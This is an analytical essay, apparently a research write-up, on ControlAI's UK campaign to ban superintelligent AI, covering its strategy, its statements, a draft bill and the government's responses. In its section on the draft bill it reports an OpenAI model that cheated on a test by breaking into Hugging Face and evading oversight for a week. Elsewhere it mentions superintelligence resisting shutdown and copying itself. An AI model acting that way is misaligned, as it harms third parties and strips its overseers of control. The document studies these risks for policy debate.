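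The campaigns also share some supporters. Lord Browne, who supported the deepfake statement, later helped lead the parliamentarians' call for tighter rules on AI. Alex Sobel, who introduced the 2026 bill to ban superintelligence, was one of the 41 MPs on the 2024 list.

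## Participants' accounts of why the group narrowed to superintelligence

ControlAI finished its deepfake campaign in June 2024, and by November it was briefing UK lawmakers about superintelligence. Its leaders have given two explanations for the change, one about money and one about ideas. Both appeared in 2026, more than a year after the change, in posts written mainly to argue for something else.

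### Money or ideas

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, published on 21 February, Alfour (2026) explained the narrowing in terms of funding. He wrote that the group began with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", which covered extinction risk "but also many other things". It later raised money for a long campaign on superintelligence. It first used what he called traditional methods, could not tell how much they were achieving, and then adopted the Direct Institutional Plan.

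In April, Miotti and colleagues wrote in a footnote to their fundraising post that they had refined their thinking after the early campaigns and had worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024. They did not mention funding as a reason for the change.

Alfour co-wrote the April post, so the two accounts are not independent. They agree on the order of events, and both reasons could be true, since the group could have changed its mind and found a willing donor in the same few months. If money was the obstacle, the leaders wanted to campaign on superintelligence from the start but couldn't afford to. If they changed their minds, they must once have thought that campaigning on deepfakes was a good use of a small group's time. The April post supports the second explanation, since it calls the deepfake campaign sincere and expresses pride in it. Alfour was less positive about the campaign,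 telling a reader who challenged him that this part of his essay was an argument against running more campaigns of that kind.

Each explanation also suited its audience. Alfour was accusing much of the AI safety field, including its funders, of steering people away from plain talk about extinction. He complained that people often asked him during fundraising why he did not support some less "problematic" project. His account, in which money decided the group's early subjects, fits that complaint. The April post was an appeal to donors, who would probably rather support an organisation that learns from experience than one that follows its funding. Neither post names the early funders or says when the money for the long campaign arrived. A dated grant specifying the work it funded would do more to settle the question than either recollection.

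### What the leaders had already written in 2023

The leaders saw superintelligence as a danger before 2024. Conjecture's leaders recommended pushing for a ban in June 2023, and ControlAI asked about one in its first poll that October. In the same month, Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, made much of the same case for candour that Alfour repeated in 2026. They argued that many people in AI safety privately wanted to stop the race to build ever more powerful AI but publicly asked for something milder, and that what these people called strategy was lying.

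That post appeared on 24 October, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. Within weeks ControlAI was campaigning on the EU AI Act, and then on deepfakes, without giving extinction as a reason in its main public texts. The "refined" thinking must therefore have been mostly about method, specifically whether to take the extinction argument straight to politicians and whether to drop everything else.

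Alfour's explanation better accounts for the gap between what the leaders believed and what the group campaigned on. A new organisation with little money had good reason to choose subjects with a deadline or wide public support. But money was probably not the only reason. Miotti and Wasil hoped that deepfake laws would create safeguards against later threats from AI, so the leaders may also have seen the early campaigns as steps towards their main goal.

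### The two texts of October 2024

*The Compendium* explains why its authors expect superintelligence to cause extinction. They treat intelligence as mechanical processes that computers can learn to carry out, and see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line, and understand little of what goes on inside them. Once such systems can do AI research, they can help build stronger successors, and this could lead to systems that people can't control. Such a system might cause extinction without hating people, by pursuing its goals with as little regard for them as a construction company has for an ants' nest.

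The authors argue that nobody is on course to prevent this. They regard alignment as an enormous scientific problem that receives very little effort, and believe existing policies let companies continue until somebody proves there is danger. They blame the race largely on people who believe that whoever builds superintelligence first can create a utopia. One reader, commenting below *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, doubted this and asked whether money was the stronger motive. The argument for a ban doesn't depend on the answer, because a company racing for profit would be just as hard to stop by voluntary means.

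*A Narrow Path*, the policy plan that goes with this argument, has three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would build international institutions strong enough to keep those laws in place despite rivalry between states. In the third, researchers would work out how to build very powerful AI that remains under human control. The plan would therefore postpone superintelligence, but the ban could become permanent if that research never succeeds.

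The first phase would ban superintelligence, as well as AI systems that can improve other AI systems or break out of the computers they run on. Developers would have to be able to show the limits of what a system could do, and governments would restrict how generally capable AI could become.

The rule against AI improving AI could easily cover too much, since programmers use ordinary software at every stage of building a model. When a reader found the rule too onerous, Miotti replied that it applied only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation, and not to software that people write themselves. He thought this would leave most harmless programs alone. The rule would still cover a language model that writes code for training its successor, so it would burden the leading AI companies but have little effect on most of the software industry.

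These two texts are the best contemporary evidence for the date in the April post. They show that by October 2024 the group's leaders had written down the argument and the policy that ControlAI has campaigned on ever since. They do not show whether the money came before or after.

### How the Direct Institutional Plan works

ControlAI published the Direct Institutional Plan in March 2025. Under the plan, campaigners first draft policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone with a role in the democratic process, including lawmakers, officials and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. The plan is simple enough for others to copy, and by early 2026 Torchbearer Community had started a training programme for volunteers who wanted to use it.

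Alfour describes the work as four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets politicians' attention through unsolicited emails and the public's through advertising. It informs politicians in person, and Alfour says he shares the Statement on AI Risk more often than any other text. He says the group mostly skips persuasion, since people already care about staying alive. At the end of each briefing, staff ask the lawmaker to support the campaign statement. Action comes later and has to suit the individual lawmaker, because most can do little on their own.

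Miotti and colleagues compare the process to a sales funnel, in which a company measures how many potential customers move from each stage to the next. A new recruit can then take one figure and try to raise it. Their best example is Canada, where a single employee without policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. The public side works in a similar way. In April 2026 the group had 180,000 email subscribers, and about 2% of them, or roughly 3,600 people, acted each time it asked them to contact their representatives.

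Alfour's account does not quite fit the dates. He puts a period of "traditional methods" between the new funding and the plan, but ControlAI dates its systematic briefings from November 2024, four months before it published the plan. In February 2026 he also credited the plan with more than 150 UK briefings in "little more than a year", a count that must include some of those early meetings. The group had most likely been using the method before giving it a name. If so, the period of traditional methods was either very short or fell partly in the months before November, when the group had not yet said publicly that it had changed course.

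### Why only one issue

Miotti and colleagues start with the goal of an international ban and work out what it would require. Governments would have to negotiate it, but ministers and officials rarely take bold positions by themselves. They respond to colleagues, advisers, family, the news, legislators and voters. They can ignore a demand from one small faction, so knowledge of the risk has to spread throughout society.

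That knowledge also has to be about extinction in particular, because a ban would require countries to accept slower progress in general-purpose AI and give up some of its economic and military advantages. They might also have to offer incentives to governments that refused to join, or punish them. A minister worried about jobs or deepfakes can settle for a retraining scheme or a deepfake law. On this argument, only people who believe that human survival depends on a ban will insist on one when less demanding measures are available. A vague dislike of AI could do harm by producing laws that satisfy the public while companies continue towards superintelligence.

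Alex Amadori, who works at ControlAI and co-wrote the April post, has since explained why the group thinks half-measures would fail. Amadori argues that any plan to build superintelligence safely has to overcome three obstacles. Rival countries might go to war unless they could be sure that nobody was about to gain a decisive advantage. Competition would push developers to neglect safety. And a developer that succeeded would hold more power than any company or group of countries should be trusted with. The third obstacle matters even to people who expect alignment to be easy. Amadori made this argument in 2026, so it explains the group's present confidence better than its decision in 2024.

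The April post cites the environmental movement as a warning. It argues that environmentalists welcomed anyone with warm feelings about nature, became entangled with anti-capitalist groups and ended up opposing nuclear power, carbon capture and market-based policies that could have reduced emissions. It concedes that lack of focus only partly explains the movement's failures.

Another part of the explanation is surely that fossil fuels were cheap and almost every industry used them, and a more disciplined movement would have had the same difficulty. The comparison is more helpful to ControlAI if it includes the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out a specific group of chemicals, and the treaty worked. That campaign was narrow, but it could also point to measurable damage, and industries could switch to substitutes. A ban on superintelligence would have to succeed before the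 damage occurred, and there is no obvious substitute for what the companies hope to build.

Another of Miotti's reasons for keeping the message narrow is that he does not want a ban to strengthen a movement against technology in general. He would consider that a bad outcome, though better than extinction. This fits the campaign statement, which describes the benefits of specialised AI to science and medicine.

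Some critics think that spreading awareness could make the danger worse. One argued that Elon Musk and others responded to early warnings about AI by founding companies to build it, and that politicians who learn how powerful it might become could start an arms race. Amadori answered that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research whatever warning they hear, whereas many people share decisions in a democracy, so those decisions should be more cautious. Amadori also said that mass awareness was an "absolute requirement" for a ban, so there was no point in weighing the possible side effects of awareness one by one.

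The second answer is weaker than the first. Even if a ban is impossible without mass awareness, a campaign could spread awareness, fail to win the ban and leave governments more eager to build superintelligence. ControlAI's leaders accept that risk because they believe everyone will probably die without a ban. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely has good reason to worry about the side effects.

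The leaders also don't mention a possible benefit of the early, broader work. The group may have found it easier to ask for a meeting about extinction when a politician such as Sobel already knew its name from a less alarming subject.

### What counts as a lawmaker's declaration

To stop its staff drifting into other subjects, ControlAI has an internal rule for counting the public declarations lawmakers make after its staff have personally briefed them. A declaration, such as a speech in parliament, a newspaper article or an interview with a major outlet, counts only if it explicitly mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence. By April 2026 the group had counted 21 in the UK.

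If an MP attends a briefing and then makes a speech about AI and unemployment, ControlAI does not count the speech, however critical it is. It also does not count a speech about extinction by a peer it has never briefed. Miotti and colleagues say they even consider it a failure if staff spend time promoting concern about job losses, AI ethics or autonomous weapons. None of the 64 endorsements that ControlAI claimed for its deepfake policy would have counted under this rule.

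The rule is a little less exact than they suggest. In the main text of their post, a declaration about preventing superintelligence is enough, but in a footnote they say it must cover extinction risk specifically. An MP who called for a ban on national security grounds would count under the main text but not under the footnote.

The rule is good evidence that the group narrowed its work, because it gives staff a reason to turn down easier successes. It is less useful for measuring influence, since a lawmaker who was already worried about extinction might accept a briefing and then make a speech they would have made anyway. Miotti and colleagues are too confident when they write that staff with such clear targets are in no danger of fooling themselves about their progress. When a reader asked about this problem, Amadori answered more carefully that the group had changed its targets before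 to bring them closer to what it cared about.

### Signing, persuading and legislating

Alfour wrote his essay to explain why so few organisations had tried the direct approach. He blamed what he called the Spectre, a tendency in the AI safety community to keep finding respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction. For example, a worried investor can put money into Anthropic, a programmer can join a company's safety team or test its models, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that seldom mentions extinction. He wrote that each choice is defensible, but that together they meant the public and politicians heard about the danger ten years late. Experts had told ControlAI that politicians were not ready for talk of extinction, but Alfour thought the group's 112 UK supporters proved the experts wrong.

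An outside source supports part of this history. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a field that preferred long technical posts and closed meetings to public campaigning. But it says many people kept quiet because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence, a reason Alfour's essay largely passes over. The article does not consider that fear paranoid. Their silence may have been a mistake, but it was not necessarily due to cowardice or self-interest.

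Alfour's critics mostly accepted that politicians would listen, but disputed how much their signatures mattered. One counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters, or about 5% of the 650 members of the House of Commons. He looked up five of them at random and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. For comparison, he noted that 33 MPs had signed another motion about AI that month. Five is a very small sample, but it shows that a signature can mean little more than agreement at the time of signing. The critic also noticed that Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Alfour had dismissed this kind of work as a distraction, but it gave Lake something concrete to say.

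Another reader argued that attention and information may be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that passing a law that stops companies making a great deal of money requires lawmakers to accept the reasoning behind it. Alfour replied that this was easy to say when the statements existed and the laws did not, and asked for a more precise test of what made an action "real". He aims for a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

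That plan is reasonable, but it doesn't show that persuasion can be left out. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but lawmakers still have to be persuaded that superintelligence could arrive soon, that it would probably cause extinction, and that a ban would work well enough to justify its drawbacks. Alfour seems to include some of this under "information", so part of the disagreement is about what that word covers. Still, a lawmaker can learn that famous scientists are worried without concluding that they are right. One commenter pointed out that many influential people had presumably read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book making the same case at length, and that policy had changed little.

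The briefing figures are encouraging but do not settle this. Based on Alfour's figures, up to three-quarters of the UK lawmakers the group briefed may have become supporters, while the April post puts the share at one in two. Some supporters may have signed without a briefing, which would explain the difference. Even half is a high rate for a subject that most of the lawmakers had reportedly never discussed. However, politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who do not.

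Miotti and colleagues write that lawmakers are unimpressed when a scientist has signed one statement about extinction and then said little more, because it "sounds weak and almost fake". A lawmaker who signs ControlAI's statement and never returns to the subject could be criticised in the same way. The group's decision to count declarations as well as signatures suggests it recognised the problem.

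In his essay, Alfour was less open to the question of whether a signature amounts to regulation. He called it fair, but asked readers whose first thought was to ask it to consider why they were looking for reasons to dismiss his evidence. His reply turns a disagreement about evidence into one about motives without answering the question.

### Habryka's charge and the replies

Miotti's list of dates was a reply to Oliver Habryka, who had already criticised the deepfake campaign. Later in 2026, below a post by Miotti and Alfour about Anthropic, Habryka wrote that ControlAI's leaders had been "quite consistently deceptive". He accused them of "strategic conflation of AI existential risk with other issues to win political battles". According to Amadori, he also said that they had tried to make people coy about existential risk. When others asked for evidence, Habryka pointed to the deepfake campaign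 and to a private call with Alfour.

Habryka and Alfour had already discussed the call publicly in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, had written a post on LessWrong to correct what he saw as misconceptions about the company. One comment parodied the post as a public relations exercise by a tobacco company, and another suggested that OpenAI might be professing concern for safety without acting on it. Alfour asked Habryka to delete some of the comments. He later explained that he mainly wanted the insults removed, because people should not invite guests and then let others abuse them. Habryka thought the comments were serious criticism, and recalled that Hilton had not wanted them taken down.

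Amadori dates the call to 2023, but it must have been in 2022, because Habryka and Alfour placed it more than a year earlier when they discussed it soon after *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* appeared. ControlAI did not exist then, and Alfour was helping to run Conjecture. The comments were about OpenAI's sincerity, and nothing in the published conversation suggests he wanted people to stop discussing extinction. The episode is therefore poor evidence for the charge against ControlAI. However, it is somewhat at odds with his later essay, in which he criticised the AI safety community for being too anxious to avoid offending friends at AI companies.

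Amadori complained that Habryka began with a serious accusation, where most readers would see it, and retreated to much smaller ones when challenged. This fairly describes the evidence Habryka offered, because neither a deepfake campaign nor one request to a moderator shows consistent deception.

Miotti lists 11 public statements made between September 2023 and May 2026. The list shows that the leaders have spoken openly about extinction for years, but does not support his further claim that they were "essentially the first" to talk about it systematically in the mainstream media. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had warned of extinction in TIME in March 2023, and the Statement on AI Risk made international news that May.

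The gap in the list during the EU and deepfake campaigns is weak evidence, because the list has another gap in the year after October 2024, when ControlAI was briefing lawmakers about extinction and published the Direct Institutional Plan. The campaign pages from the first year are better evidence.

The Bletchley Park campaign mentioned human extinction prominently, but the main EU texts and the deepfake statement did not give it as a reason. A politician could have supported either later campaign without knowing that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction.

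This somewhat supports Habryka's suspicion about motives, but "conflation" is the wrong word. The deepfake statement asked for a ban on deepfakes and kept the subject separate from extinction, so nobody who signed it was misled about what it demanded. The fault, if there was one, was leaving out a reason that mattered to the people asking for the signature. ControlAI's EU and deepfake campaigns did not meet the strict standard that Alfour now applies. In the discussion of his essay, he wrote that many people consider it dishonest for someone who believes in extinction risk to work on AI policy without making that belief abundantly clear.

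The clearest example of conflation comes from the campaign that did talk about extinction. In late 2023 the banner on ControlAI's X account showed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with the quote "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction." Amodei had actually put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation" at between 10% and 25%. ControlAI used the top of his range and replaced a catastrophe that people might survive with extinction. A LessWrong user called the banner misleading at the time. It was a serious misquotation on the subject the group cares about most, and Habryka could have made a stronger case with it than with the deepfake campaign.

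## The text of the demand from binding regulation to prohibition

ControlAI wants governments to ban superintelligence, but the text that UK lawmakers sign when they join its campaign asks only for binding regulation. The group had published a plan for a ban by October 2024, and has since made both demands at the same time to different audiences. It did not start with regulation and later switch to a ban.

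### The texts in date order

*A Narrow Path*, from October 2024, is ControlAI's earliest full plan, and it begins with a 20-year ban on superintelligence. A few months later, in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* to the US government, the group called this plan its "comprehensive policy proposal" on superintelligence, but it still introduced itself as working on global security risks from advanced AI in general.

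The UK campaign statement has three short paragraphs. In the first, ControlAI notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In the second, it contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". In the third, it makes its demand, arguing that the UK can have the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

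That promise comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto. *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation*, an article by the Christian charity CARE, quotes Labour's pledge to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A Labour MP could therefore sign ControlAI's statement without departing from party policy. The statement does not define superintelligence or mention a ban, and a law that only required safety tests and incident reports would satisfy it.

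Miotti was already asking for more in TIME, where his October 2025 article was titled "We Need a Global Movement to Prohibit Superintelligent AI". In another TIME article, in September 2026, he told governments to prohibit superintelligence now. Yet in December 2025 he was speaking in Britain about mandatory standards for AI, which he thought necessary within a year or two, according to CARE.

A third version of the demand reached the House of Lords in January 2026. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who had signed the campaign statement, asked the government about its plans for "an international moratorium" on developing superintelligent AI. He opened the debate by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A moratorium is normally temporary, so this version went further than regulation but not as far as a permanent ban.

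ControlAI's statement for Germany is much closer to the group's own position. It defines superintelligent AI as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend ...". It calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit their development, borrowing a phrase from nuclear arms control. The German page says that Canada should negotiate this regime, a copying error that suggests the group adapted the text from a Canadian version.

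The German text is also less accurate about the evidence. Its second paragraph says that scientists and company heads warn that AI "poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". This overstates the 2023 Statement on AI Risk in the same way as the group's homepage. The UK wording, that reducing the risk should be a global priority, is accurate.

| Text | AI concerned | Demand | Who it would apply to | Can it end? |
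|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | Superintelligence, and AI with forbidden abilities such as improving other AI systems | National bans, then international institutions to maintain them | Developers in all participating countries | The first phase is meant to last 20 years |
| UK campaign statement, in use by 2025 | "The most powerful AI systems", undefined | Binding regulation | Developers of those systems | It contains no ban |
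| German statement, undated | AI that can compromise security, escape oversight and upset international stability | An international prohibition | Developers at home and abroad | It gives no end date or condition |
| Draft UK bill, 2026 | AI that can seriously damage UK security by defeating the state's main authorities | A criminal ban and a duty to seek a treaty | Anyone doing the work in the UK, including the government | It has no expiry date, so Parliament would have to repeal it |

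ControlAI's position on how a ban might end has become less definite. *A Narrow Path* planned for researchers to eventually work out how to build very powerful AI under human control. In 2026, Miotti wrote that it was "unclear to us" whether the work after a ban would ever include developing superintelligence safely. He was certain only that a global ban had to come first. By contrast, the best-known public call for a ban would keep the prohibition in place until there was widespread public consent and scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures signed that call in 2025.

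### What a UK signature supports

Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, signed both that call and ControlAI's statement. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argued that the UK should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it globally. Lord Goldsmith, another supporter, wants an international prohibition "until we know what we are dealing with and how to contain it".

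Other supporters have asked for much less. The bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, wanted a watchdog for AI in the public sector and minimum testing standards for AI companies. Baroness Berger wanted guardrails and more investment in British AI. Viscount Camrose, who as a minister rejected the deepfake amendments that ControlAI supported, has also signed. All of them could honestly sign the same sentence about binding regulation, so a signature alone is not evidence that a lawmaker supports a ban.

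Alex Sobel has used the signatures in arguments for a ban. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, Sobel (2025) proposed that the government's promised AI bill should make "the pursuit of superintelligence illegal". He then wrote that he was not alone, and cited the more than 100 parliamentarians behind ControlAI's statement. He did much the same in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published by PoliticsHome in the summer of 2026, when the number had passed 125. Both times he described the statement accurately, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that all these lawmakers wanted a ban.

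ControlAI also asks different things of politicians and the public. On its page about its UK work, it invites people to write to their MPs and "call for legislation prohibiting" the development of superintelligence. The campaign statement it asks MPs to sign commits them to less than that.

The UK wording seems to have stayed the same while the rest of the campaign became more explicit. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quoted sentences in December 2025 that were still on the group's website the following May, and Sobel still summarised the demand as "binding regulations" in the summer. If ControlAI added a ban, it would have to ask every supporter to sign again, which gives it a practical reason to leave the text alone.

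### The kill-switch amendment

In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill about protecting important computer systems. ControlAI advised on the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the definition as a situation reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious weakening of national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale. Ministers would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

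Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. That summer Sobel was still encouraging the House of Lords to take the idea forward in the autumn. He was pleased that American politicians were considering similar powers. According to DW, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, the day after OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged a serious security incident.

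The amendment is a separate demand from the ban. It would not ban anything in advance, and ministers could use it when no superintelligence was involved, for instance against a criminal cyberattack using ordinary AI. ControlAI's post *Stopgap Measures to Address Immediate AI Security Threats*, which appears on Miotti's forum profile, is another sign that the group now also asks for protection against present dangers. "Stopgap" implies that these measures are temporary.

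Sobel's main reason for the kill switch was that the country is unprepared for attacks on critical infrastructure. He said the switch would not be enough, because he expects a superintelligent system to resist shutdown and copy itself, and that it would be useful mainly against weaker systems. ControlAI gives a further reason, saying that it advises on amendments and debates to make Parliament more aware of the threat from superintelligence. The amendment uses the same definition of superintelligence as the German statement, and ControlAI pointed out that if the amendment passed, superintelligence might be defined in law for the first time.

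Asking for a kill switch is in tension with the group's argument that half-measures can satisfy the public while companies carry on. A government could adopt the kill switch, announce that it had dealt with dangerous AI and refuse the ban. But the two measures are compatible in practice, and ControlAI's draft bill contains a similar emergency power alongside the prohibition. The ban remains the group's main goal, but it is no longer its only request to lawmakers.

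### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI published the bill the day before Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). An earlier draft had been on the group's website for months. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted in September is almost identical to the one in that draft, so the central idea seems to have stayed the same, though other details may have changed.

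The draft defines an AI system broadly, as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers have not fully specified. Such a system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage UK security by defeating or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike the German definition, it does not require the system to act autonomously. A cyberweapon under full human control could therefore count if it were powerful enough, even though the law is about machines that escape human control.

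ControlAI also wants to control three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources** are measurable inputs, above all computing power. The largest providers would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose.
- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology.
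- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The first is automated AI research, in which AI systems choose aims or methods that no person has approved before each important stage.

It would be a crime to intentionally develop a superintelligence, to help someone else do so, or to recklessly risk doing either. Deliberately making an AI system significantly better at a precursor skill would count as helping, and so would automating AI research. Running a superintelligence would be a separate offence. A developer charged with doing any of this work intentionally could not use as a defence its expected benefits or compliance with a voluntary safety code, such as the responsible scaling policies that ControlAI opposed in 2023.

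Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £1 billion, the maximum would be £100 million, plus up to about £137,000 for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model, its training data and the hardware used to build it, except for anything needed as evidence.

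Staff could also be liable. The draft would treat anyone partly responsible for an offence as having committed it, unless they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known about it and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. But it would require ministers to protect whistleblowers and to reduce liability for people who report accidents or help expose someone else's offence.

The home secretary would be the regulator and could delegate enforcement to another public body. In his 2025 article, Sobel suggested the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, for this role. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres and test a model without letting its developer watch or keep the results. This secrecy would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests. The home secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months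 at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

The international part would require the home secretary to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide. Ministers would have to hold an international meeting on this at least twice a year and consult the other Five Eyes countries (the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). They could choose whether to consult China, although a treaty without China would not bind one of the two leading AI powers.

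The criminal ban would apply only when a substantial part of the work happens in the UK, so it would affect Google DeepMind's London researchers but not an American company that trained and ran its models entirely in the US. ControlAI accepts this limit, describing the national ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

The draft also has some careless errors. One section sets the penalty for breaking a subsection that is about how often ministers must review a document, while the offence itself is two subsections later. Parliament could easily correct this, but ControlAI had presented the draft as a full bill prepared with top parliamentary lawyers.

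The bill has made no documented progress since its introduction in September. MLex noted that MPs often introduce bills of this kind to raise awareness. The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the same month, would go further by subjecting offending companies to what his office's release summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

### The definition applied to an OpenAI model

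Sobel's strongest recent example is GPT-5.6 Sol, an unreleased OpenAI model involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Sobel, OpenAI's systems were looking for ways to cheat in a test and broke into Hugging Face to steal the information they needed. Ahmed wrote that the agent had reportedly been outside for a week before OpenAI realised.

GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly an AI system under the draft, but probably not a superintelligence. It got past the safeguards of two companies, neither of which is among the authorities the draft lists. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and the FBI knew about it before OpenAI did. A prosecutor would have to show that the model could carry out a comparable intrusion against the British police or armed forces and seriously damage the country's security. The test is what a system can do, so the prosecutor could rely on experiments,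 but a break-in at a technology company would not be enough.

The German definition leads to the same answer for a different reason. The model did escape human oversight on its own, but to meet the definition it would also have to be able to compromise national security and upset international stability.

The rules on precursors give a different result. Breaking into computer systems without meaningful human direction is one of the listed skills, and the model had just done so. If OpenAI had deliberately trained it in the UK to become much better at this, the company could be guilty of helping to develop superintelligence, and the managers responsible could face life in prison. If the improvement had been a side effect of general training, the court would presume a substantial risk. The prosecution would then have to show that the company acted unreasonably in ignoring that risk or going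 ahead despite it.

The bill would still allow GPT-5.6 Sol to run, but could make building a better version a crime. In practice the ban would begin well below superintelligence, at about the level of the leading models of 2026. This fits ControlAI's argument that governments must act before anyone builds the dangerous system.

ControlAI's polling does not measure support for such a law. In 2023 and again in 2025, YouGov found 60% support for a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI. The bill does not compare AI with human intelligence, and respondents may well have been thinking of something far more advanced than the models it would restrict. ControlAI has published no poll results on life sentences or on limits on existing kinds of AI.

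### The government's reply

Ministers have answered questions about superintelligence in much the same way since 2025. In a written answer for the technology department on 12 November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the government had to take the possibility seriously. She also said that AI "is already regulated in the UK" under a range of existing rules. Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, repeated the sentence about uncertainty and said the AI Security Institute's job was to gather evidence about the risks.

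The reply is true but does not answer ControlAI's demand. A company that uses AI still has to obey the law, and existing rules can deal with many of the harms. But those rules do not stop a developer from training a more powerful model. Browne pointed out that the AI Security Institute tests companies' models only on a voluntary basis. Labour's own manifesto promise also implied that the existing rules were not enough for the most powerful models.

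In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government, told the Lords that the institute had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over 18 months and was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control. By July the government was planning a bill on regulation, but its stated purpose was growth. On 16 July a minister told the Lords that the new law would help the country to seize the opportunities of AI, and again relied on the institute for safety.

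On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A power to shut down data centres would fit that description far better than a ban, so ControlAI's secondary demand may have a better chance than its main one.

Sobel thinks the politics have become more favourable. The AI minister now attends cabinet, and the UK will chair the G20 in 2027, when Sobel wants AI safety on the agenda. He also quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, who said that the best plan was not to build superintelligent AI yet and that the world should try hard to achieve this. Irving's view carries weight because he worked at the institute the government relies on, but it is not government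 policy.

### Definition, verification and lost benefits

In the January exchange, the government told the Lords that the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it were both still debated. ControlAI's own texts use different thresholds, which supports the point about definition. The draft bill avoids part of this problem because it is based on what a system can do, but someone still has to measure that. Under the draft, an improvement in a precursor skill is significant if a suitable expert would consider it a meaningful increase, and experts hired by a company and by the prosecution could easily disagree.

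A worldwide ban would also need a way to catch cheating. Under the draft, the treaty should include inspections that give "a reasonable degree of assurance of compliance", but negotiators would have to work out how to achieve this. Computing power is the easiest part to monitor, because training the largest models takes great numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors could count the chips and ask what they were being used for. Automated AI research would be much harder to detect, because from outside a data centre it may look like any other heavy computing job. Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models to test for precursor skills, and countries that regard those models as military secrets would be reluctant to give it.

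Browne thinks governments have a strong reason to comply anyway, because no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control. Sobel likewise argues that a superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. This claim is central to the disagreement about a treaty. If every major government believed it, each would have little reason to cheat. But a government that thought its own scientists could control a superintelligence would see a chance to gain a decisive advantage while its rivals complied.

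The third objection is that a ban would deprive people of the benefits of more advanced AI. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down "will cost lives", as California Insider reported. ControlAI answers that specialised systems for science and medicine could continue. That is a good answer for a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, but it is less convincing for general-purpose models, because training that improves a model's ability to write medical software may also improve its ability to break into computers. The draft would require ministers to regulate even abilities that are harmless in themselves if they are likely to improve a precursor skill.

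The bill gives useful work some protection. The burden on developers would have to be proportionate to the risk, and the home secretary would have to explain to Parliament, before setting any precautions, why they went no further than necessary. Ministers would have to review that explanation at least every six months. How much useful AI the country lost would depend heavily on these later decisions, which MPs could not know when voting on the bill.

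## Outside assessments of the narrower campaign

By May 2026, 125 UK lawmakers had signed ControlAI's campaign statement, which calls for binding regulation but not a ban. Most judgements of the campaign start from the number of signatories, and nearly every count comes from ControlAI. On 11 November, ControlAI (2025) announced on Bluesky that Lord Goldsmith was its 90th supporter, less than a week after reporting 85. The May figure appears in a study by lgonza and a co-author, who took it from ControlAI.

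### The supporters

| Date | Supporters | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
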